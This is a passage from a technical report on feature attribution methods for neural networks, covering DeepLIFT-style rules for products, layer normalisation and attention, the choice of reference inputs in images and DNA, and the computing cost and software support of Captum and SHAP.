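| Symmetric | 5.5, 8, 9.5 | 1 |
| (ab) first, then c | 5, 7.5, 10.5 | 0.996 |
| (bc) first, then a | 6.5, 7.5, 9 | 0.997 |
| (ac) first, then b | 5, 9, 9 | 0.995 |
| Fixed order a, b, c | 1, 4, 18 | 0.83 |
| Fixed order c, b, a | 12, 8, 3 | 0.85 |
| No interactions | 1, 2, 3 | 0.15 |

Only the last rule fails completeness, and in VMamba its scores summed to almost zero. The other rules all accounted for the whole change in the output but produced different maps, so completeness doesn't determine how to divide an interaction.

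The rule for the running state mattered even more. The symmetric rule passes scores from each state back to the previous one using the average of Āₜ on the reference and on the input. Using only the input's value gave a map with a rank correlation of 0.94, and using only the reference's value gave 0.54, although both versions were complete.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation puts activations on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a fixed weight and bias to each. With only two activations, and ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero, the normalised values are always 1 for the larger activation and −1 for the smaller. Their gradients with respect to the activations are therefore zero, even though changing the activations from (0, 2) to (4, 0) raises the first normalised value from −1 to 1.

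Kakati and Puhan split the operation into steps that already have rules:

1. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the Linear rule applies.
2. The variance is the average of the squares of the centred values. Each square is a product of a number with itself, so the two-factor rule applies.
3. The scale, one divided by the standard deviation, is a nonlinear function of the variance alone, so the Rescale rule applies.
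4. Multiplying each centred value by the scale is another product of two factors.

The fixed weight needs only the Linear rule, and the bias cancels. In the example, the first centred value goes from −1 to 2 and the scale from 1 to 0.5. By the two-factor rule, the change in the centred value contributes 3 · 0.75 = 2.25 and the change in the scale contributes −0.5 · 0.5 = −0.25. Passing both back to the activations gives attributions of 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to the rise of 2.

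### Checking the sums

MambaLIFT has a rule for every operation, so it can attribute the whole difference between the logits. Kakati and Puhan compared the sums with their targets at 138 points inside the smaller network and 194 inside the larger one. The largest relative error was about 2 · 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

Kakati and Puhan also deliberately introduced four faults into the program. One fault used the wrong slope for a nonlinearity whenever its input was the same as on the reference. Every sum was still correct, because the wrong slope was multiplied by a difference of zero. A second test revealed the fault, because the multipliers didn't approach the ordinary gradient as the reference approached the input, as they should. For this test, Kakati and Puhan had to switch off a special rule in the convolutional layers that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign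 as the change in a unit's output.

### Scores and interventions

MambaLIFT also divides the logit difference among the internal mechanisms of each block of the network. To see whether these scores predicted what the mechanisms do, Kakati and Puhan reset one mechanism at a time to its reference value and measured how far the logit fell. The rank correlations between the scores and the effects were weak:

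| Mechanism | Rank correlation, depending on the reference |
|---|---|
| New content entering the state | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| Content that bypasses the state | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| τ, B and the readout weights together | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| Memory carried between steps | −0.11 to −0.03 |
| All of the scan's mechanisms together | 0.24 to 0.33 |

Resetting the memory in all blocks at once gave an even clearer mismatch. With random noise as the reference, memory accounted for 30% of the logit difference, but resetting it raised the logit by 29% of that difference instead of lowering it.

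Some disagreement between an input's score and the effect of resetting it is unavoidable. If two factors of 2 are multiplied and the reference is zero, each factor gets a score of 2, but resetting either one lowers the output by 4. When Kakati and Puhan used a reference very close to the input, scores and effects agreed to within 0.14%, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the mismatch. It comes from interactions and nonlinearities over larger changes. The scores divide up the logit difference, but they don't predict what disabling a part of the network would do.

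### Holding attention weights fixed

A transformer's attention layer lets each position in a sequence collect information from the others. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It multiplies a position's query by the other positions' keys to get attention scores, and a softmax turns these into weights that sum to 1. The layer then multiplies the values by these weights and adds up the results. Both factors in each multiplication are activations, and the softmax makes every weight depend on all the scores.

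One could break the softmax down into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products, as MambaLIFT does with layer normalisation, but research on transformers has mostly used a simpler method. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposes conservative propagation, which treats the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants during the backward pass, fixed at their actual values. The attention layer is then linear in the value vectors, so all the relevance passes through them.

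Fixing one factor of a product gives the whole interaction to the other, like the fixed orders in the table of three-factor rules, so a word that directs attention to another word gets no credit for it. Like LRP, the method also divides up the output rather than its change from the reference. In the normalisation example, fixing the scale at 0.5 gives the activations (4, 0) scores of 1 and 0, which add up to the output of 1. Multiplying the same slopes by the differences from the reference (0, 2) gives 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, less than the actual rise of 2.

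A transformer's feed-forward layers also need a rule. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers left out the nonlinearities in these layers. The later identity rule passes a unit's relevance through its nonlinearity unchanged, as basic LRP does.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also propagates relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys, rather than fixing the attention weights, as *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains. It splits products evenly and approximates the softmax with a Taylor expansion. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches and found that the expansion retained 0.29 of the relevance, while fixed attention weights retained 0.82. On one image transformer, however, AttnLRP's rule located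 the object better.

HiLRP extends the fixed-weight approach to image transformers with more varied designs. It sorts their operations into four types (linear maps, products of activations, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements) and has one rule for each. A new network built from these operations needs no new derivation, though a state-space model would need a fifth rule. Conservation is only approximate at the pixels. On five networks, the pixel scores summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit.

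Leaving a single normalisation layer without its own rule can do much more damage. Multiplying all the activations by the same number leaves the normalised values unchanged, so gradient×input scores taken through an ordinary normalisation layer sum to zero. When Nishankar and colleagues ran AttnLRP on the five networks without rules for their special layers, the scores summed to zero on four of them and to about three times the logit on the fifth. Yet on every network, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in at least 80% of the images, so a heatmap can look plausible even when the scores' sum is completely wrong.

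### How softmax hides influence

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a form of saturation specific to attention. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two attention scores shifts its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The first two scores are redundant in the same way as the two inputs of the saturated network at the start of this report.

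The gradient shows why the influence disappears. If sⱼ is the weight of position j and gⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ)

A position with little weight contributes little to the sum. If the positions with large weights all carry similar information, their differences gⱼ − gₖ are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

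Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes backpropagation in three ways. First, it computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the derivative for the first score is 0.49 · 0.02 · (1 − 0) = 0.0098. Doubling the temperature changes the weights to about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the same expression gives 0.042, before applying a constant factor for the temperature. GIM also holds the normalisation scale constant and halves the gradient at products.

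The halving corrects the same double-counting as in the LSTM. In Edin and colleagues' example, an activation of 3 is multiplied by a weight of 4 to give a query of 12, and by a weight of 5 to give a key of 15. The product of the query and key is 180. Multiplying the product's gradient by the activation's change from zero gives 360, and halving this gives the correct 180.

This works only because both factors are zero on the reference. If the activation is 2 on the reference, the product rises from 80 to 180. The estimated rise from the gradient is 120, and halving it gives 60, which is further from the true rise of 100. The symmetric rule, which averages each factor's two values, gives exactly 100. Edin and colleagues also point out that halving is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other. They acknowledge that the higher temperature relies on the assumption that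 a change affects all the interacting scores together, which isn't always true.

In tests on seven language models, GIM beat DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in nearly all cases and AttnLRP in the majority. One measure was how far the predicted probability fell after the words with the highest scores were removed. For Llama 3.1 8B answering yes/no questions, the fall was 0.31 with DeepLIFT, 0.40 with integrated gradients, 0.61 with AttnLRP and 0.60 with GIM. Of GIM's changes, the temperature change often mattered least. On the same task with Llama 3.2 3B, GIM scored 0.72 with or without it, but only 0.49 without the fixed normalisation scale and 0.47 without the halving.

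The advantage didn't carry over to smaller medical models. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three networks on three tasks with hospital records. DeepLIFT did worse than random scores in three of the nine cases, all with networks that use attention. GIM did worse than random in two, while integrated gradients never did. Fan and colleagues suspect that self-repair explains DeepLIFT's failures and that GIM may need much larger transformers, but tested neither explanation.

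### Scores for a language model's internal activations

Researchers also use references to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. The reference is usually a second prompt that differs in one relevant detail, such as two swapped names. In activation patching, they replace one internal activation with its value on the second prompt and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component, so they often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in the activation between the prompts. This estimate has the same form as a DeepLIFT score, with a gradient in place of the multiplier.

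*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with slopes from LRP. It holds the attention weights and normalisation scales constant, halves the gradient at gates and uses the identity rule for activations. The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must identify which of two people received an object. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 with gradients to 0.956 with RelP. Comparing the estimates with actual interventions gives stronger evidence than checking that the scores add up, though this test covers one simple task.

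Edin and colleagues used GIM to score the connections between components. On a benchmark that measures how much of a model's behaviour the highest-scoring connections preserve, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for a version based on integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain gradients. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM and integrated gradients were about equal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the integrated-gradients version to find candidates for the components that represent whether something is alive, then tests them with further experiments.

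Applying integrated gradients to an internal activation requires another choice, because the activation doesn't generally move at constant speed as the input moves along its line. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) distinguishes several versions. The earlier two-layer network, h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and y = ReLU(h + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), shows how far apart they can be:

- Conductance follows h as the input moves and adds up the effect of each change in h, which gives h a score of 0.67.
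- A common shortcut averages the gradient for h along the same line and multiplies it by the total change in h, which gives 0.33.
- A third version applies integrated gradients to the last layer alone, which gives 0.5, as before.

With x₂ included, the conductance scores add up to the output of 1, and so do those of the third version. The shortcut's scores add up to only 0.67, because it ignores that h changes fastest when the output is most sensitive to h. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes conductance as the most principled version but notes that recent benchmarks don't use it. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) does use it, combining its scores with those of GradientSHAP and four other methods for the last layer of a language model that classifies Alzheimer's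 disease.

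## How the choice of reference changes the result

By completeness, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′) for every reference x′, so checking the sum can't reveal a badly chosen reference. Changing x′ changes the difference being explained. In the investment example from the first section, C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂, a person with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second ends up with $115,000. Compared with someone who invested nothing, the attributions are $105,000 and $10,000, which explain where the person's capital comes from. Compared with someone who put in $100,000 and $500, they are $0 and $5,000, which explain why the person will be $5,000 richer than the other.

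The first investment gets $0 in the second comparison although it supplies most of the money. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and single-reference Shapley values all give zero to a feature that has the same value in the input and the reference, however much the model relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the reference is all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of 0, even though that level would be fatal.

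### One patient, two comparisons

Changing the reference can also make an explanation more useful. In 2019, Chen and colleagues trained a network on health data from about 14,400 people to predict death within 15 years, and explained its prediction for a 67-year-old man twice. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex were the main reasons for his high predicted risk. Neither mattered when they compared him with men over 60, and he may have had no particular cause for concern. Doctors would rarely compare a man of 67 with a group that includes much younger people, so the second explanation is probably more useful to them.

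Both explanations are correct. One accounts for the gap between his risk and the average person's, the other for the gap between his risk and that of his peers. Neither measures how high his risk is. If his scores against men over 60 add up to zero, his risk is typical of that group but may still be high.

### References for images

The usual reference for an image is a single colour, most often black. Shrikumar and colleagues used black, represented by zeros, for handwritten digits, where it is the background and means that there is no ink. In a photograph, black is a colour like any other. A feature's score is its multiplier times its difference-from-reference, so if black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel of 0.05 needs a multiplier 20 times as large as a white pixel's to get the same score. Gradient×input has this problem too, because it implicitly compares with zero. Users can replace zero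 with another reference by multiplying the gradient by the difference from that reference, as Shrikumar and colleagues did in their DNA experiments.

Chen and colleagues showed the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Dark regions of the images got low scores when the reference was all zeros. When they instead averaged the attributions over 1,000 randomly sampled references, dark regions got scores where one would expect them. They illustrated this with a few pictures but did not measure it.

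Averaging over several references can also move the blind spot to a different input value instead of removing it. If a model's output equals its input, an input of 1 with references 0 and 2 gets attributions of +1 and −1, which average to 0. In a linear model, a pixel whose brightness equals the average of the references therefore gets zero attribution. Deep networks are not linear, so the attributions may not cancel exactly, but the CIFAR-10 pictures don't rule out cancellation for mid-tones.

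*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* goes through several alternatives, each with an assumption of its own:

- **Maximum distance** replaces every pixel with the allowed value farthest from it, so no pixel matches its reference. But the result is a kind of harsh negative, which contains a lot of information about the original picture and hardly represents its absence.
- **Blur** removes detail and keeps the broad areas of colour. Pixels that resemble their neighbours change little, so the scores favour edges and texture.
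- **Uniform noise** favours no colour, but in any single draw some pixels match the image by chance and get scores near zero. It also treats pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in real images are usually alike.
- **Gaussian noise around the image** compares the picture with disturbed copies of itself. Averaged over many draws, this comes close to SmoothGrad.
- **Training images** are realistic, and they replace the assumption about a colour with one about the data.

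Using the mean of the training data requires only one reference, but that reference may be an input that can't exist, such as a person whose value for a yes/no feature is 0.4. Sampling real examples avoids this, but the scores then depend on how many are sampled. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which applies Deep SHAP to recordings of brain activity, uses 40 random training examples as references and warns that smaller sets may give unstable scores. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of references. It is about 16% of the spread between scores from single references when there are 40 references, and about 3% when there are 1,000.

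### How much the maps change

Kakati and Puhan measured the effect with MambaLIFT, their extension of DeepLIFT. They explained 1,000 photographs with eight references and compared each set of attribution maps with the maps for a mean-colour reference. The output difference in the table is the average amount the attributions had to account for.

| Reference | Output difference | Rank correlation with the mean-colour maps |
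|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Slight blur | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| Medium blur | 7.76 | 0.19 |
| Strong blur | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| Noise, one draw | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Noise, average of four draws | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The black and mean-colour references give almost the same output difference, and both sets of attributions correctly add up to it, yet they rank the pixels almost independently of each other. Judged by the network's output, both references are equally empty of the object, so the output gives no reason to prefer one. With a slightly blurred photograph as the reference, the network can still detect much of the object, so the output difference is smaller and the scores describe only what the fine detail adds.

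Random noise explains some of the disagreement, since averaging four draws raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.39. It can't explain the low correlation for the black reference, which involves no random draw.

Some coarser results depended less on the reference. When Kakati and Puhan ranked the network's blocks by how much they contributed through the scan, the rankings for different references correlated at 0.88 or more. But the share of the output difference they attributed to memory carried between steps was 10% with a mean-colour reference, 30% with noise and 56% with strong blur.

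The choice of reference can also change which method looks better. In one test, Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the mean colour, starting either with the lowest-scoring pixels or with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how much higher the logit stayed, on average, in the first case. Integrated gradients scored 0.32 with a mean-colour reference, 2.11 with strong blur and 2.52 with noise. The version of MambaLIFT they preferred scored 3.75, 3.74 and 4.10 with the same references. A simpler version scored 2.05 with a mean-colour reference, less than integrated gradients with noise. When a comparison gives each method a different reference, the difference in scores may therefore come from the references rather than the methods.

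The mean-colour reference did not do best here, although such a test might be expected to favour the reference that matches its way of removing pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives some evidence that matching helps. When its tests removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images, references drawn from training images or uniform noise mostly did best, but the blurred reference did equally well when the test blurred the pixels. In another test, which removed a box around the centre of each heatmap, all the references performed about equally, and only slightly better than random scores. The article does not name a best reference.

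### Shuffled DNA

Regulatory genomics, the field DeepLIFT came from, has largely settled on using shuffled copies of the sequence being explained as references. An all-zero reference is awkward for DNA because each letter is encoded as a single 1 among four inputs, so all zeros represents a sequence with no letters. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper mainly used the background frequencies of the letters, 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G at every position, although no real sequence contains such a blend. It tried shuffled sequences in its appendix.

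Most current software shuffles the letters while preserving the count of every dinucleotide, or pair of neighbouring letters. For example, AGATACA and ATACAGA each contain the pairs AG, GA, AT, TA, AC and CA once, but only AGATACA contains the motif GATA. According to *UniChrom*, the shuffle keeps basic properties such as the proportion of G and C while breaking up potential motifs. In a single shuffled copy, roughly one letter in four still matches the original by chance and gets a score of zero, so researchers average over many copies.

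*Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2022) compared the options on artificial sequences with motifs at known positions, modelled on data from five types of human cell. It tested how well DeepLIFT's scores separated the letters inside motifs from the rest. Shuffled references consistently beat both zeros and background frequencies. Using more shuffles improved the results, but little after 20. The choice of reference mattered more than whether the Rescale rule was used throughout or RevealCancel was added in the fully connected layers.

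However, the benchmark may overstate how well shuffled references work. Prakash and colleagues made their sequences by inserting motifs into dinucleotide-shuffled DNA, so shuffling one of them again produces something very like its own background, which isn't guaranteed with real DNA.

Twenty shuffles are now common. They are the default in tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap* function, and several recent studies use the same number:

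- *ChromBPNet*, a model that predicts which stretches of DNA are accessible to proteins;
- *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, which predicts the traces that bound proteins leave on DNA;
- *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, a study of how cells control an immune signal.

*Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* uses 100 dinucleotide-shuffled references. *ETNet* and *UniChrom*, which predict interactions between distant stretches of DNA, also use dinucleotide shuffling. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* also averages ChromBPNet's DeepLIFT scores over several versions of the model, each trained on a different split of the data.

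### Neutral to whom?

An input that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral to the network. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, trained networks to recognise the binding sites of five proteins. They ran the networks on sequences made entirely of N, the symbol for an unknown letter, and on random DNA. The table shows the average predicted probability of a binding site.

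| Input | CTCF | GATA1 | MAX | SP1 | TBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real binding sites | 0.797 | 0.950 | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.745 |
| All N | 0.596 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.200 | 0.187 |
| Random DNA | 0.303 | 0.718 | 0.861 | 0.946 | 0.983 |

For CTCF, the network classifies even a blank sequence as a binding site. For TBP, it gives random DNA a higher probability than real sites, so with random DNA as the reference, a typical site's attributions would explain why it scores lower than random DNA. Neither a blank sequence nor random DNA is a suitable reference for all five proteins, but a single forward pass on a proposed reference gives the score that the attributions will be measured against.

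Shuffling has a less obvious limit. It preserves a sequence's composition, so the attributions can't show the effect of composition, even if the network relies on it. When Han and Kim shuffled the real TBP sites, the network's output was still 0.72 higher than for sequences without a site. The unshuffled sites averaged only 0.745, so the order of the letters explained almost none of the output. Using integrated gradients, Han and Kim recovered the TBP motif no more often than chance. They conclude that this happened because the network hardly used the motif, not because the attribution method failed.

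### Can the reference be exploited?

The best-known criticism comes from Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2019). They added a constant to every input of a network and adjusted its biases to compensate, so the predictions and gradients stayed the same. But the heatmaps from gradient×input and from integrated gradients with a zero reference changed.

For example, suppose a model computes 2x₁ + x₂ from two pixels, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. For a picture with a white first pixel and a black second pixel, the output is 2, and a zero reference gives scores of 2 and 0. If we instead code black as −1 and white as 0, the model 2x₁ + x₂ + 3 gives every picture the same output as before. The same picture is now (0, −1), and its scores against a zero reference are 0 and −1, because zero now stands for white instead of black.

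In a linear model, shifting pixel i by mᵢ adds wᵢmᵢ to its score. Someone who controls how the pixels are encoded can therefore choose a different shift for each pixel and make the heatmap show almost any pattern without altering a prediction.

The test is a strong argument against using zero without considering what it represents, but a weaker one against references in general. Zero means black in the first coding and white in the second, so the two sets of scores compare the picture with different references. If the reference is black in both codings, (0, 0) in the first and (−1, −1) in the second, the scores are 2 and 0 both times. The problem still matters in practice because many image networks receive normalised pixels. In Kakati and Puhan's experiment, an input of all zeros meant the mean colour. If two papers both report "a zero reference", one may therefore have used the mean colour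 and the other black, the pair whose maps correlated at 0.11.

A more ordinary abuse needs no access to the coding. If a lender explains each refusal by comparing the applicant with others from the same postcode, postcode always gets a score of zero, even if the model relies heavily on it. Technically, this is the same step as comparing the 67-year-old with men over 60. Here it is misleading because a refused applicant would want to know whether their postcode counted against them, and this comparison can't show that.

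The simplest protection is to report the reference as an actual picture, sequence or group of people, together with the model's output for it. Readers can then see which difference the scores explain. They also need a way to tell how much the result depends on the method, which many papers don't offer. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86% used a single interpretation method. They recommend at least three, plus a control in which the method explains shuffled sequences. The control shows what kind of scores the method produces when there are no motifs to find, so it serves a different purpose from using shuffled sequences as references.

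Averaging over several references makes the result depend less on any one of them, and it is the correct calculation for marginal SHAP values. But the user still has to choose a distribution of references, such as the lender's group of neighbours.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest starting from the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a digit, the answer is a blank page, and for a patient it may be people of the same age, but there is no obvious answer for a photograph of a goldfinch. Kakati and Puhan chose the four noise references because they scored highest on one set of 1,000 images, then evaluated the method on another 1,000. Using separate images keeps the evaluation fair, but they selected the references that best predict the effect of painting pixels over with the mean colour, which may not be what a user wants to know.

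## What the methods cost in time, memory and engineering

Running the network takes up most of the computation needed for an explanation, so the number of passes gives a first estimate of the total. The table lists the passes needed to explain one output for a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features. The counts assume 100 references for methods that average over references.

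| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Passes for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient×input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Deep SHAP, K references | K + 1 | K | 201 |
| Integrated gradients, m steps, one reference | m | m | 40 to 600 |
| Expected gradients, s samples | s | s | 400 |
| Random orders of n features, r orders | about r · n | 0 | 10,000 per order |
| Kernel SHAP, s coalitions, K references | s · K | 0 | about 1,000,000 or more |
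| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ · K | 0 | about 2 · 10³⁰¹² |

The figures for integrated gradients are based on the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and those for expected gradients are based on the SHAP library's default of 200 samples. Averaging full integrated gradients over all 100 references would take 4,000 to 60,000 passes.

Methods that use a backward pass need the same number of passes for any number of pixels, although each pass takes longer on a larger image. Kernel SHAP's regression has 10,000 coefficients, one per pixel. Completeness determines one of them from the others, so without regularisation the regression needs at least 9,999 coalitions. Running each coalition with 100 references takes almost a million forward passes. Grouping the pixels into 100 patches would reduce the minimum to 9,900 passes, but would give scores for patches instead of pixels.

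Software can take more passes than necessary. Captum reruns the input with every reference and sends multipliers back through both, so Deep SHAP takes 400 passes instead of 201. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* shows that the excess is much larger for exact Shapley values, because the library goes through every order of the features separately. Ten features require more than 36 million runs, even though they form only 1,024 different coalitions.

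Backward methods also take longer when there are more outputs to explain, because each output needs a new backward pass, whereas Kernel SHAP can use the same runs for all of them. By default, SHAP's DeepExplainer, the library's version of Deep SHAP, explains every output of the model. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and 100 references, this takes 100,000 backward passes per image. Users can restrict it to the highest-scoring classes.

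### Bias and variance

Exact Shapley values would take far too long to compute for an image, so users have to choose between the fixed bias of Deep SHAP and the random error of sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which measures how much the results scatter from run to run.

For the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), with a reference of zero, the Shapley value of x₁ is 1.5, but Deep SHAP always returns 1.33, a squared error of 1/36. Sampling adds the features in a random order and gets 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average of N orders has an expected squared error of 1/(4N). This equals Deep SHAP's error at nine orders, so sampling needs more than nine to be more accurate on average.

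Nine orders take little computation for two features, but for the 10,000-pixel image they would take about 90,000 forward passes. The break-even point also depends on the network, and users normally can't calculate it because they don't know the bias.

Pairing each random coalition with its complement can make sampling more efficient. In the example, one member of the pair gives 1 and the other gives 2, so a single pair averages to the exact value of 1.5. A 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on boosted trees. Kernel SHAP with such pairs converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features with the most variable effects did better.

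Sampling methods can estimate their own variance and stop once it falls below a threshold. But the ranking of the features may still change with more samples, so the survey suggests stopping only when such a change is very unlikely.

Deep SHAP's scores also vary if the user draws new references at random. When the references are shuffled DNA sequences, tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* makes the scores reproducible by fixing the random seed, but a different seed would still change them. SHAP's documentation describes 100 background samples as good and 1,000 as very good. Going from 100 to 1,000 references takes ten times as long and reduces the sampling error to about a third.

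FastSHAP trains a second network to predict Shapley values in one forward pass, and the extra training is worthwhile if a user needs many explanations of the same model. For tabular data, Chen and colleagues suggest using decision trees instead of a neural network, since TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for trees.

### Measured times

The number of passes a method needs can be a poor guide to its running time. Kakati and Puhan timed several methods on the smaller of their two VMamba networks, using a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this type of network, has its own backward rules but uses no reference.

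| Method | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Gradient×input | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| MambaLRP | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 0.191 | 1.18 |
| MambaLIFT, one reference | 2.17 | 0.54 |
| MambaLIFT, four references in turn | 8.66 | 0.54 |
| MambaLIFT, four references together | 3.17 | 2.26 |

MambaLIFT with one reference took 80 times as long as gradient×input and 11 times as long as integrated gradients, though based on its number of passes it should be only a little slower than gradient×input. Integrated gradients took only seven times as long as gradient×input, less than expected from its 30 steps. It also used about eight times the memory, probably because the graphics card processed many steps at once.

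Kakati and Puhan attribute MambaLIFT's slowness mainly to double-precision arithmetic (64 bits per number instead of the network's usual 32) and to the separate backward pass for each reference. The separate passes can't explain the time for a single reference. Their program also computes VMamba's scan one step at a time and stores every intermediate state, which probably slows it further. MambaLRP took only twice as long as gradient×input, so special backward rules don't have to be slow. Without a timing in single precision, it is unclear how fast MambaLIFT could be.

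Captum's documentation states that its DeepLIFT is significantly faster than integrated gradients, which fits the pass counts, but it gives no timings.

Processing the four references together was 2.7 times as fast as processing them in turn, but used four times the memory. At that rate, processing 100 references at once would need more than 50 GB. Captum's version of Deep SHAP puts all pairs of inputs and references into one batch, so ten images with 100 references make 1,000 pairs, or a batch of 2,000. If the batch doesn't fit into memory, the user can split the references into equal groups and average the results, which gives the same scores.

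### A rule for every operation

Gradient-based methods need little programming because standard software already computes the derivatives; integrated gradients, for example, only calls the gradient function repeatedly. DeepLIFT has to replace the derivative at every nonlinear operation, and if its code misses one, the software uses the ordinary derivative there without warning.

An attribution library can easily miss a ReLU in PyTorch, where a programmer can write one either as a module, which is an object that belongs to the model, or as a call to a function such as F.relu. These libraries typically attach hooks, pieces of code that run whenever a module does. A function call has no module to attach a hook to. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1 with a reference of 0, a missed ReLU gets a slope of 1 instead of 0.0099, so the attribution is 10.1 instead of 0.1.

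gabrieltseng, who contributed PyTorch support to the SHAP library, explained why it relies on modules. PyTorch used to give access to the inputs of each function in its backward pass, but this became impossible for more and more functions as developers rewrote them in C++.

### What Captum and SHAP support

Captum has hooks for twelve kinds of module: eight activation functions, three forms of max pooling, and softmax. Its code from June 2026 also intercepts many function calls during the forward pass, including common activation functions, exponentials, squares, products, divisions and matrix multiplication. It uses the symmetric rule for products and breaks softmax down into exponentials, a sum and a division.

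The list of intercepted functions still omits SiLU, an activation function that VMamba uses. When a SiLU's input goes from 0 to 2, its output rises by 1.76, but the ordinary derivative gives a contribution of 2.18. If the programmer writes SiLU out as x · sigmoid(x), Captum recognises both operations and the contribution is correct. The list also omits PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation and its function for computing attention in a single call.

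Captum can't reach the sigmoids and tanh functions inside PyTorch's built-in LSTMs, so users have to build their own version of the network. Captum also stops with an error if the model uses the same activation module twice, because each module can store only one pair of inputs and outputs. Creating a separate module for each use solves this.

The SHAP library's description of Deep SHAP lists Shapley-based rules for maxima, softmax, products and divisions. In TensorFlow, the library can override the gradient of each operation. Its PyTorch support is still labeled preliminary and depends on modules, but multiplying two activations directly doesn't use a module.

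SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) show that DeepExplainer has been slow to gain support for new operations. It gained support for PyTorch's SELU activation in May 2024. Even Identity, a layer that returns its input unchanged, needed its own addition in June 2025, and Flatten, which only rearranges numbers, followed in October 2025. The September 2026 preview of the next SHAP version adds no operations to DeepExplainer.

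Neither library offers RevealCancel. The original program from the Kundaje Lab does, but its developers tested it with TensorFlow 1.14, a version from 2019, and refer users with other architectures to different software.

### What the sum check catches

Completeness provides a quick test for missing rules. By default, SHAP stops with an error if the scores don't add up to the output minus the average output for the references. Captum's version of Deep SHAP can report the gap for each reference separately, so errors with opposite signs can't cancel in the average.

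In the missed-ReLU example, the check would find attributions totalling 10.1 for an output change of 0.1. It can also raise false alarms, and in March 2025 SHAP's developers fixed tolerances that were too tight. Users can switch the check off. One developer on GitHub did so to get tests of PyTorch models to pass, but warned that the SHAP values might then be inaccurate.

The software can pass the check without dividing the credit sensibly. Suppose two activations are 5 and 4, both are 0 on the reference, and the network takes the larger one. If the programmer writes this as an element-by-element maximum, Captum assigns them 3 and 2, which are the Shapley values. If the programmer writes it as max pooling, Captum assigns them 5 and 0. Both pairs add up to 5, so both pass the check.

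## How the methods perform in tests on trained networks

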